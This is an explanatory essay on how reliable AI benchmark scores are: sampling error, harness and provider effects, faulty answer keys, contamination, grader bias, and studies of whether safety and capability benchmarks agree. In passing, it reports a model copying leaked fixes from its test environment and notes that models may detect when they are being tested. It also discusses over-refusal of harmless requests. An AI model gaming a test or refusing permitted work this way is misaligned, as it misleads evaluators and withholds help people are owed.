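Benchmarks owe much of their early success to this kind of modesty. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* traces them to DARPA, the US defense research agency, which had funded AI researchers who promised far more than they delivered. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. By the late 1980s, DARPA wanted a better way to judge progress, so it began to set concrete problems, publish data for solving them, and test the results on data that the developers had not seen. In MNIST, a later benchmark of this type, models identify handwritten digits in small images. The best models now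 get about 99.87% right, and measuring this doesn't require a theory of reading.

On this reading, a score estimates what NIST calls generalized accuracy, a model's success on similar problems. According to the paper, the estimate is justified if the developers did not use the test data to build the model, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. These conditions concern statistics and data collection, and none requires defining a construct.

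A still more modest reading is that a benchmark shows only which model is better. The strongest evidence for this comes from ImageNet, a set of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. Recht and colleagues later built a new test set using the original procedure. The models did about 11 to 14% worse on it but kept their ranking. Other image collections have produced similar results, so models that did better on ImageNet usually did better elsewhere too, though their exact scores differed.

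However, anyone who accepts these limits must give up several conclusions. For example, they can't infer from a score on one dataset alone how well a model will do on another. That inference, which the paper calls extrapolation, needs evidence that performance holds up when the data or the problem changes.

A benchmark score shows that a model has a general ability only if the benchmark represents that ability well. ImageNet has some odd features as a test of image classification. It has 1,000 categories, and 120 of them are dog breeds. Models also get five guesses per image, so a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full credit for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Similarly, a laboratory can't conclude from a benchmark score that its model can reason unless the benchmark represents reasoning well.

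Low scores also become harder to interpret. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest in sociology, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American 15-year-olds, such as their school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. This doesn't establish that such outcomes are unpredictable, because the data had missed important facts, as researchers found when they interviewed some of the families. One child had better grades than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

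Even a benchmark used only as a contest needs some of the evidence it seems not to need. When researchers resampled the Fragile Families test data, the winning model for school grades changed more than half the time. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) argues that a method can also look superior for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as the choice of benchmark. The evidence from ImageNet may not apply to today's language models, because the companies that build them choose their own training data. Another paper titled *Position* (2025), which opposes giving AI systems tests designed for humans, cites work showing that rankings are stable only when developers train all the models on the same data.

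Benchmarks influence what developers build. Many developers have used HellaSwag, a benchmark meant to test common sense, to guide the development of language models, but *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that it does not adequately measure commonsense reasoning. A developer who picks the training method with the highest HellaSwag score may therefore be improving something other than common sense.

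## How large are the errors in AI test scores, and are their sources known?

A developer who chooses between two training methods by their benchmark scores needs to know whether the gap between the scores is larger than the errors in them. Engineers track such errors with an error budget, which lists each source of error and its size. Some errors are random and average out as testers add items. Others shift the score in the same direction on every item, so adding items makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the error.

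### Sampling error

Suppose a model gets 70% of 500 items right. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, because the number of items is under a square root.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that it can greatly understate the standard error when they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

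Some of the error comes from randomness in a model's answers, which testers can average out by asking each question repeatedly. In an example where the model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, Miller calculates that a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest depends on which questions are in the test. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce the randomness. At temperature zero, a model that had been getting a true/false question right 60% of the time would get it right every time. Repeated runs would then agree, but scores would vary more from question to question.

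Testing two models on the same items measures the gap between them more precisely than testing each on a separate set. Suppose Model A solves 350 of 500 items (70%) and Model B solves 325 (65%). If each model had answered its own random set of 500, the standard error of the 5-point gap would be about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 11, so we could not rule out a tie. Now suppose both models answered the same 500 items. Both solved 282 and both failed 107, so the gap comes entirely from the other 111, of which A alone solved 68 and B alone solved 43. The standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 9. The estimate is more precise because the models tend to fail the same items, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and its effect on the gap largely cancels out.

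The right error estimate also depends on the claim. In NIST's 2026 guidance, Keller and colleagues show that the usual formula is valid for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The formula overstates the error in benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the benchmark's own questions, because only the variation between runs matters there. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together, much like item response theory. On data from 22 language models, this gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower confidence intervals. The method needs more assumptions, though testers can check some of these against the data.

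### Prompts, harnesses and providers

None of these formulas covers the choices testers make when setting up a test. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks on many models, compared several of these choices.

The choice of prompt had the smallest effect. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so Epoch AI could not distinguish these differences from chance, and runs with identical settings varied by about as much. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% for four prompts on MMLU. These effects are far smaller than the 76-point swing that Apollo cited, which was a maximum, but a change of one or two points can reorder closely matched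 models. Averaging over several prompts reduces the effect of relying on a single prompt, while adding test items does not remove it.

The harness mattered more. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, another model, by up to 15. An even larger gap appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap was large at every level:

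| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

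ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Both scores can be right, but it is a mistake to compare one model's Standard score with another's Provider Adapter score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, made this mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. That comparison gave Astra a lead of 92 points, but its lead was 55 points when both models were tested on the Standard harness.

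The company that hosts the model can matter as much as the harness. Epoch AI ran open models through different providers while keeping everything else the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports, based on Epoch AI's chart, that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others. Some providers returned empty or incomplete answers, and others refused requests that came too quickly. One did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so three supposedly different levels gave the same performance. This gap probably overstates the error in careful work, because Epoch AI deliberately counted technical failures as wrong answers after up to three retries. For its published scores, it normally reruns the test until the failures are gone.

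### Wrong answer keys and leaked solutions

Even a perfect setup can't correct a wrong answer key. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items reject every correct answer. A model that solves 90% of the items, faulty or not, will score 81%, and one that solves 70% will score 63%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 18. A model that solves everything will score 90%, and all of its apparent failures will come from faulty items. Faulty items therefore account for a larger share of apparent failures as models improve. Adding items helps only if the new ones have a lower error rate.

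In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests accepted only one way of writing the code. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit selected problems that o3 often failed, but the 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full 500. If none of them could be solved from its description, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 84%.

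OpenAI recommended that researchers switch to SWE-bench Pro. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, disputed the recommendation. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro also and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Mathematics benchmarks have had errors too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI now lists the old and corrected versions as separate benchmarks, and their scores are not directly comparable.

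Faulty grading can also raise scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

Contaminated training data usually raises scores too. OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, where a model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that rejects every other correct solution. Its score may then be higher than any model could get without having seen the fixes. An agent can also find solutions during the test. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, appeared to beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because the test environment accidentally included the projects' later history, and the model copied the fixes from it.

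More items from the same public source would be just as likely to have leaked. New items that testers keep secret would help, and a drop in a model's score on them would suggest how much the leak had raised its score on the old items. But the drop measures that effect only if the new items are as hard as the old ones.

### Splitting the variance

A difference in scores between harnesses is an error only if the claim is about the model alone. For a company that buys the model and harness together, the difference is part of what it wants to measure. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, splits the variation in scores into parts, and testers then decide which count as signal and which as error.

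Suppose two models attempt two items many times, with these success rates:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Average | 75% | 45% | 60% |

Each model's average differs from the overall average of 60% by 10 points, and each item's average differs from it by 15. If only these differences mattered, Model A would solve Item 1 in 60 + 10 + 15 = 85% of its attempts, but it succeeds in 90%. The extra 5 points are an interaction between system and item, meaning that A does better on this item than the averages alone would give. The interaction is 5 points, up or down, in all four cells.

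Squaring these differences gives a variance of 100 for the systems, 225 for the items and 25 for the interaction. The residual variance comes from the luck of a single attempt. It is large, averaging 2,050 in our example, because the model scores either 0 or 100 on each attempt.

Now suppose testers find the same variances across many models and items. When they rank the models, the item variance drops out, because a hard item lowers everyone's score. The interaction and the residual can change the ranking, but they shrink as the number of items grows:

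reliability = system variance / (system variance + (interaction + residual) / number of items)

With 20 items, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 2,075/20), or 0.49. It is 0.83 with 100 items and 0.96 with 500.

Suppose also that the harness suits some models better than others, which adds a variance of 50. If the testers use only one harness, adding items does not reduce this variance. Reliability with 100 items falls to 0.59, and even infinitely many items could not raise it above 100/150, or 0.67. Running the same 100 items through a second harness and averaging the results would raise reliability to 0.74, higher than any number of items could achieve with one harness.

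*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real data from nearly 30,000 attempts by 54 models on nine agent benchmarks. The benchmarks' reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

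Broadening the test would help more. If the goal is to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had data from only two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also found that reliability was substantially lower on every benchmark when they treated the scores as absolute values instead of using them to rank models, which matters to anyone setting a pass mark.

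### Automated graders and consistent bias

A language model that grades answers adds error much as a harness does. Messing had three AI judges rate 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In this and a second application, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that included such choices. In Messing's simulations, the usual confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that depended on the choice of judge.

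Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much using a single judge limits a benchmark's reliability. In one set of tests, judges gave scores from 0 to 5 to answers to open-ended questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. With one judge, reliability could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the test had. That estimate came from a panel of nine judges, including a deliberately weak one. When the panel included only the six current models, the limit rose to 0.80. Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench claimed in published papers. All were smaller than the smallest difference the benchmark could reliably detect with one judge from the full panel.

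Better instructions can help as much as better judges. In a comparison based on eight of the nine judges, the limit for a single judge rose from 0.62 to 0.80 when the judges used MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers. It rose to 0.99 when they instead chose the better of two answers, although that figure comes from only 11 systems.

However, pairwise judging introduced the bias toward the first answer, which the reliability figure did not reflect. Judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, once with the system's answer first and once with it second. A single judge's reliability was 0.94 with the system's answer first and 0.91 with it second, so a tester who used only one order would have found excellent reliability. Yet on average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is larger than the median improvement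 in 53 published comparisons of this kind, which was 7.0 points.

Reliability statistics don't detect an error that is the same for every system, because they depend on how scores vary. If a judge adds the same amount to every system's score, the differences between systems and the reliability stay the same. The ranking would also stay the same, but a system no better than the baseline would appear to beat it.

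The advantage of going first varied from system to system and reached 25 points for one of them. If a system always goes first, its particular advantage appears on every item and in every rerun, so the formula counts it as a real difference between systems. This can make the test look more reliable. Testers can detect the bias by swapping the order and balance it out by averaging the two results.

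Other biases are harder to balance. UK AISI reports that AI graders tend to favor answers from models in their own family and can also favor longer answers or certain styles. If every grader on a panel favors long answers, the graders will agree closely and still be wrong. Testers need an outside check, such as grades from people, to detect a shared bias like this.

A technical fault can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. When Anand first asked the judges to repeat their ratings, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service was returning saved copies of earlier responses. An analysis of those data would have found almost no random error.

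### Which errors have a published size?

The error budget is incomplete, and most of its entries come from only a few benchmarks.

| Source of error | Published size | Would more items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | About 2 points for 70% on 500 items, and up to three times as much with related items | Yes |
| Prompt | 1.4 points between four prompts on MMLU, but up to 76 points in the extreme case | No, but more prompts would |
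| Harness | Up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 to 81 on ARC-AGI-3 | No |
| Provider | About 40 points for GLM-4.6, counting technical failures as wrong answers | No |
| Faulty items | At least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and about 30% of SWE-bench Pro | Only if the new items are sounder |
| Contamination | No general figure | Only if the new items have not leaked |
| Grader's preference for the first answer | 8.6 points on average, and up to 25 | No, but swapping the order would |

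Several of these figures are worst cases, so adding them up would not give the error in a typical score. There is no general figure for contamination because it differs between models, and outsiders seldom know what a developer trained on. There is also no figure for how much scores change when models detect that they are being tested.

Using a language model to simulate the customer adds another source of error to agent tests. Caban cites work by Seshadri and colleagues in which changing the simulated customer moved agents' success rates by up to 9 points. Caban proposes combining the errors from the tasks, simulated users and graders by multiplying the shares of valid signal that survive each stage. If 70%, 80% and 75% survived, 42% would be left. Caban calls this a heuristic and could not quantify the grading stage for any of the study's five benchmark setups. Of the 55 papers on agent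 evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the proportion may differ across the field.

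## Do independent tests of the same capability agree?

An error budget covers only the errors testers have thought to look for. They can find others by measuring the same thing in a different way and comparing the results. If the results agree, that is evidence of convergent validity.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

In the early 1900s, some scientists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. The physicist Jean Perrin answered them by collecting estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. The estimates came from very different phenomena, including the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, the blue of the sky, the glow of hot objects and the decay of radium. The estimates in his 1913 book *Les Atomes* all fell between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

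The color of the sky and the decay of radium led to the same number. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist, so it was easier to believe that they did.

This reasoning works only if the methods do not share their errors. Two of Perrin's estimates, both made using similar grains suspended in liquid, were about 6.8 and 6.9, closer to each other than to the modern value. A common error, perhaps in the measured size of the grains, would explain this. If every estimate had used those grains, they would have agreed closely, and the wrong number would have seemed certain.

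AI benchmarks can easily share errors. For example, two mathematics benchmarks that draw on the same public contests may both overstate the ability of a model that has memorized the solutions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, suggests that although every mathematics benchmark has faults, there are many of them, so combining them should give a better estimate of mathematical ability. But combining benchmarks, like adding items to a single one, does not remove an error they all share.

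### Separating the construct from the method

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether tests agree because they measure the same construct or because they use the same method. Testers measure several constructs, each with several methods, and record the correlation between every pair of tests in a table that Campbell and Fiske called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises.

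Suppose testers measure reasoning and knowledge of history. They test each with multiple-choice questions and with written answers that an AI judge grades, and they give all four tests to the same models. The results, which are invented, might look like this, with each test's reliability in parentheses:

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | History, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | History, written |
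|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| History, multiple choice | 0.40 | (0.88) | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.70 | 0.22 | (0.85) | |
| History, written | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.42 | (0.86) |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.70 and the two history tests at 0.68 despite their different formats, so the tests have convergent validity. A reasoning test and a history test in different formats correlate at only 0.22 or 0.24, so the tests also have discriminant validity. When the two share a format, the correlation rises to about 0.4. This increase is a method effect, and it suggests that some models are better at multiple choice or at writing answers the judge rates highly.

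If tests in the same format correlated at 0.80 whatever their subject, but the two reasoning tests correlated at only 0.30, the scores would mostly measure how well models handle the format.

Random error also affects these numbers. It makes scores vary for reasons unrelated to any construct, so it pulls correlations toward zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

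observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two tests have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, their observed correlation is about 0.67, which is 0.9 multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (about 0.75). Two tests of nearly the same thing can therefore look only moderately related. Testers who know the reliabilities can divide 0.67 by 0.75 to recover the true correlation of about 0.9.

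The correction assumes that the two tests' random errors are independent. If both tests use the same erratic judge, its errors may raise the correlation instead of lowering it. The correction also requires accurate estimates of the tests' reliabilities. If the testers in our example had wrongly estimated the reliabilities at 0.6 and 0.7, they would have calculated a true correlation of 1.03, which is impossible.

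### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to 56 AI benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They ran the benchmarks on 53 models with between half a billion and 685 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

Few benchmarks come with a full definition of what they measure, so the researchers had to decide which ones belonged together. They read how each benchmark's developers described its aim and gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. The capability labels were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The safety labels were refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behavior and bias. Some labels are very broad. "Unsafe behavior" covers both WMDP, a quiz on knowledge that could help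 someone build a weapon, and a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The researchers then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model was barely ahead of the median one, so the ranking carried little information. On the other four, scores depended more on following the answer format than on ability. In bAbI, for example, the instructions limited answers to a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions got these questions wrong, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

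Desai and colleagues compared the model rankings from each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They then averaged the correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels.

They also looked at answers to individual questions on the 37 benchmarks that score each answer as right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and fitted two versions of the Rasch model to the rest. One version gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two versions predicted the hidden answers, measured by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.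 If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions.

### Safety tests that disagree

Benchmarks with the same capability label mostly agreed, but those with the same safety label often did not, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. Among tests of refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Safety benchmarks also agreed less at the level of individual answers. Modeling separate abilities for two benchmarks with the same label improved predictions by an average of 0.012 for capability and 0.032 for safety.

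Random error is unlikely to explain this. The published averages are not corrected for unreliability, but for a true correlation of 0.9 to appear as 0.1, the reliability of both tests would have to be as low as about 0.11. Random error also doesn't tend to turn positive correlations negative.

More likely, the benchmarks define safety differently. DecodingTrust-Fair asks models to predict people's incomes and gives better scores to models whose predictions differ less between demographic groups. Another benchmark labeled "bias" rewards models for treating groups differently when the context calls for it. A model that always treats groups alike should do well on DecodingTrust-Fair and badly on the other benchmark, even if both work as intended. The system prompt that the researchers list for the second benchmark in their appendix may have added to the disagreement, because it tells models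 to ignore protected characteristics such as race, while some of the questions reward taking them into account.

Desai and colleagues point out that a useful score can combine things that need not be correlated, so they do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, adds up five signs and would still be useful if those signs were unrelated. A safety score could work the same way, but its developers would need to say which parts it combines and why. Without that explanation, a company can't tell whether a model with a good "bias" score on one benchmark is likely to do well on another.

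One pair of safety concepts, refusal and over-refusal, did separate clearly. Their scores had an average correlation of −0.42, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This fits the purpose of over-refusal benchmarks, which researchers created to catch models that are too cautious.

### Capability tests that agree too widely

High agreement among reasoning tests is weak evidence that they measure reasoning if they agree just as much with tests of other capabilities. Desai and colleagues found that, on average, capability benchmarks with different labels ranked the models about as similarly as those with the same label, with summarization the only exception.

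The predictions for individual answers support the same conclusion. The table shows how much they improved when each model had a separate ability for each benchmark.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| A reasoning and a knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
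| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| A refusal and an over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

Assuming that two benchmarks measure separate abilities helped less when one tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge than when both tested reasoning. So in these data, "reasoning" and "knowledge" do not behave like two different abilities.

The test conditions may be partly responsible. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers told models to reply with only a letter and set an initial limit of five tokens (words or parts of words), so most models had no room to write out their working. A reasoning test may look more like a knowledge test when models have to answer immediately, and the two might be easier to tell apart if models could work through the problems first.

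Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior also correlated with capability scores, slightly more strongly than with scores on other safety concepts (an average difference of 0.04). For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe. This is unsurprising for WMDP, which tests knowledge about weapons, because a model that knows more in general will probably know more about weapons too. But a low WMDP score can also mean that the model refused to answer, since the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions.

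### Does the format matter more than the concept?

Several bias benchmarks have separate scores for gender and race. If these scores measure gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree more than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation was 0.72 higher for different groups on the same benchmark than for the same group on different benchmarks. Either a benchmark's design mostly determines its scores, or bias depends so much on the situation that "gender bias" isn't a single property.

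The researchers also compared how well a shared label and a shared scoring format explained the correlations among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They sorted the benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, short answers checked against a key, and free responses graded by a language model. Sharing a format raised a pair's predicted correlation by 0.275, and sharing a label raised it by 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of the label disappeared.

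This second result is weaker than it looks. According to the study's list of scoring methods, every benchmark in this comparison that used an AI judge tested refusal, and only one refusal benchmark did not use a judge, so format and concept overlapped almost completely. Many of the pairs with a shared format also matched a reasoning test with a comprehension test, and capability tests agree with one another anyway. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, is informative because it grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with the other refusal tests, but a single benchmark can't settle the question. Campbell and Fiske's full design would need reasoning tests with AI judges and several more refusal tests without them.

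### A bias test that may measure reasoning

Comparing benchmarks can also reveal when one measures something other than its stated target. One question in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at noticing when information is missing.

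Desai and colleagues compared accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, with scores on other bias benchmarks and on reasoning benchmarks. Its correlations with the reasoning benchmarks were stronger by an average of 0.15 in absolute value (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The researchers had reason to expect this beforehand, because in 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues had analyzed an earlier collection of test results and found that BBQ grouped with reasoning tests.

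The finding matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias result from the study's benchmarks that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. If BBQ accuracy mainly measures reasoning, a developer could raise it by improving the model's reasoning without reducing its bias. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which this comparison did not examine.

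DecodingTrust-Fair, the test of income predictions, similarly correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, by 0.14. This evidence is weaker because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the pattern in the same data. To check the method, they also tried to relabel OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, as a test of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Its original label fitted far better than any of these.

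Most of the study's conclusions also held when the researchers analyzed older and newer models separately, split at October 2024. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 for the older models and 0.38 for the newer ones. Replacing the AI judge on four benchmarks changed little. But the study included only benchmarks in which the model gives one reply to each question, so its results may not apply to tests of agents. It also included few of the largest newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, appears only in its smallest version, GPT-5 nano.

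The whole project took about 1,050 hours on specialized chips. A developer with a new benchmark could do a similar check with much less computing time by running the benchmark on some of the same models and comparing the results with the published scores.

### One factor behind many scores

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for a general ability that may affect almost every test. Psychologists have debated whether people have such an ability ever since Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He suggested that a general factor, which he called *g*, affected performance in all subjects.

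A general factor can make two unrelated skills look alike. Suppose every test correlates with the general factor at 0.85. A reasoning test and a knowledge test with nothing else in common would then correlate at 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. Now suppose two reasoning tests also share a specific reasoning ability, which correlates with each test at 0.3 and is unrelated to the general factor. Their correlation rises by 0.3 × 0.3, to 0.81. That difference would be easy to miss in noisy data. But after testers statistically remove the general factor, the two reasoning tests still correlate at 0.32, while the reasoning and knowledge tests no longer correlate.

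A larger common factor could hide a specific reasoning ability, so the overlap between reasoning and knowledge scores does not prove that models have only one ability. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the common factor in future work.

It is less clear what such a factor would be in a language model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the factor researchers extract from benchmark scores is often little more than a proxy for model size. If we tested children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary and running speed would be strongly correlated because both improve with age, though they are different abilities. Similarly, when a study includes both tiny and enormous models, benchmark scores will tend to correlate because larger models tend to do better on everything. The 53 models in Desai and colleagues' study differ in size by a factor of more than 1,000.

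The thesis criticizes two approaches. Social scientists such as Burnell have used factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores by a few hidden abilities. This method was designed for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count, so it leaves out model size. Computer scientists have reduced the scores to a few numbers and used these to predict performance on other tasks. This approach doesn't account for measurement error, so its results can reflect quirks of particular benchmarks rather than abilities.

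To combine the two, the thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects a system's hidden capabilities, which in turn affect its benchmark scores. The scores also include some error. The thesis tested all three approaches on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores. Compared with ordinary factor analysis, the new model fitted the data better for its complexity and no longer produced one dominant factor. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than the computer scientists' approach did.

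This is encouraging evidence that capabilities can be separated, but it comes from one source of data. Accounting for size also involves a judgment about what to count as an ability. Larger models often really are better at reasoning, so the part of a reasoning score that depends on size belongs in a comparison of how well models reason. It needs to be separated out only to find out whether reasoning differs from other abilities.

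### Is it enough for rankings to agree?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt sets a lower standard. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, because rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do, as they did with the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

His best evidence is an image classification experiment. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset that was as different as possible from ImageNet but had the same number of categories and a similar number of images. They used none of ImageNet's categories. People had checked the label of every image in ImageNet, while ImageNot's labels came from automatically matching web captions to word definitions, so many were wrong. The two datasets looked so different that a program could tell which one an image came from 97% of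 the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine well-known designs for image classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to much newer ones, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. Earlier studies had mostly tested models already trained on ImageNet using new images, so whatever the models had learned from ImageNet could have kept the ranking stable. Salaudeen and Hardt decided in advance to give every design the same amount of tuning, to avoid adjusting the training until the familiar ranking appeared.

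All nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the relative improvement over AlexNet was almost identical, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate on both datasets.

Wrong labels did not disrupt the ranking, and theory gives a reason to expect this. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, if labelers are unreliable, collecting only one label per item is the best way to rank models. Testers can then spend their money on more items instead of checking old ones. Adding items would not help with errors that favor particular models, such as those caused by leaked solutions.

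The experiment's nine designs cover about a decade of progress, so most of the gaps between them are large. Models with nearly equal scores could more easily swap ranks. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older image datasets. They warn against applying their result to benchmarks used as measures of a model's capabilities, because they studied only whether benchmarks identify better designs.

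### When some models have studied for the test

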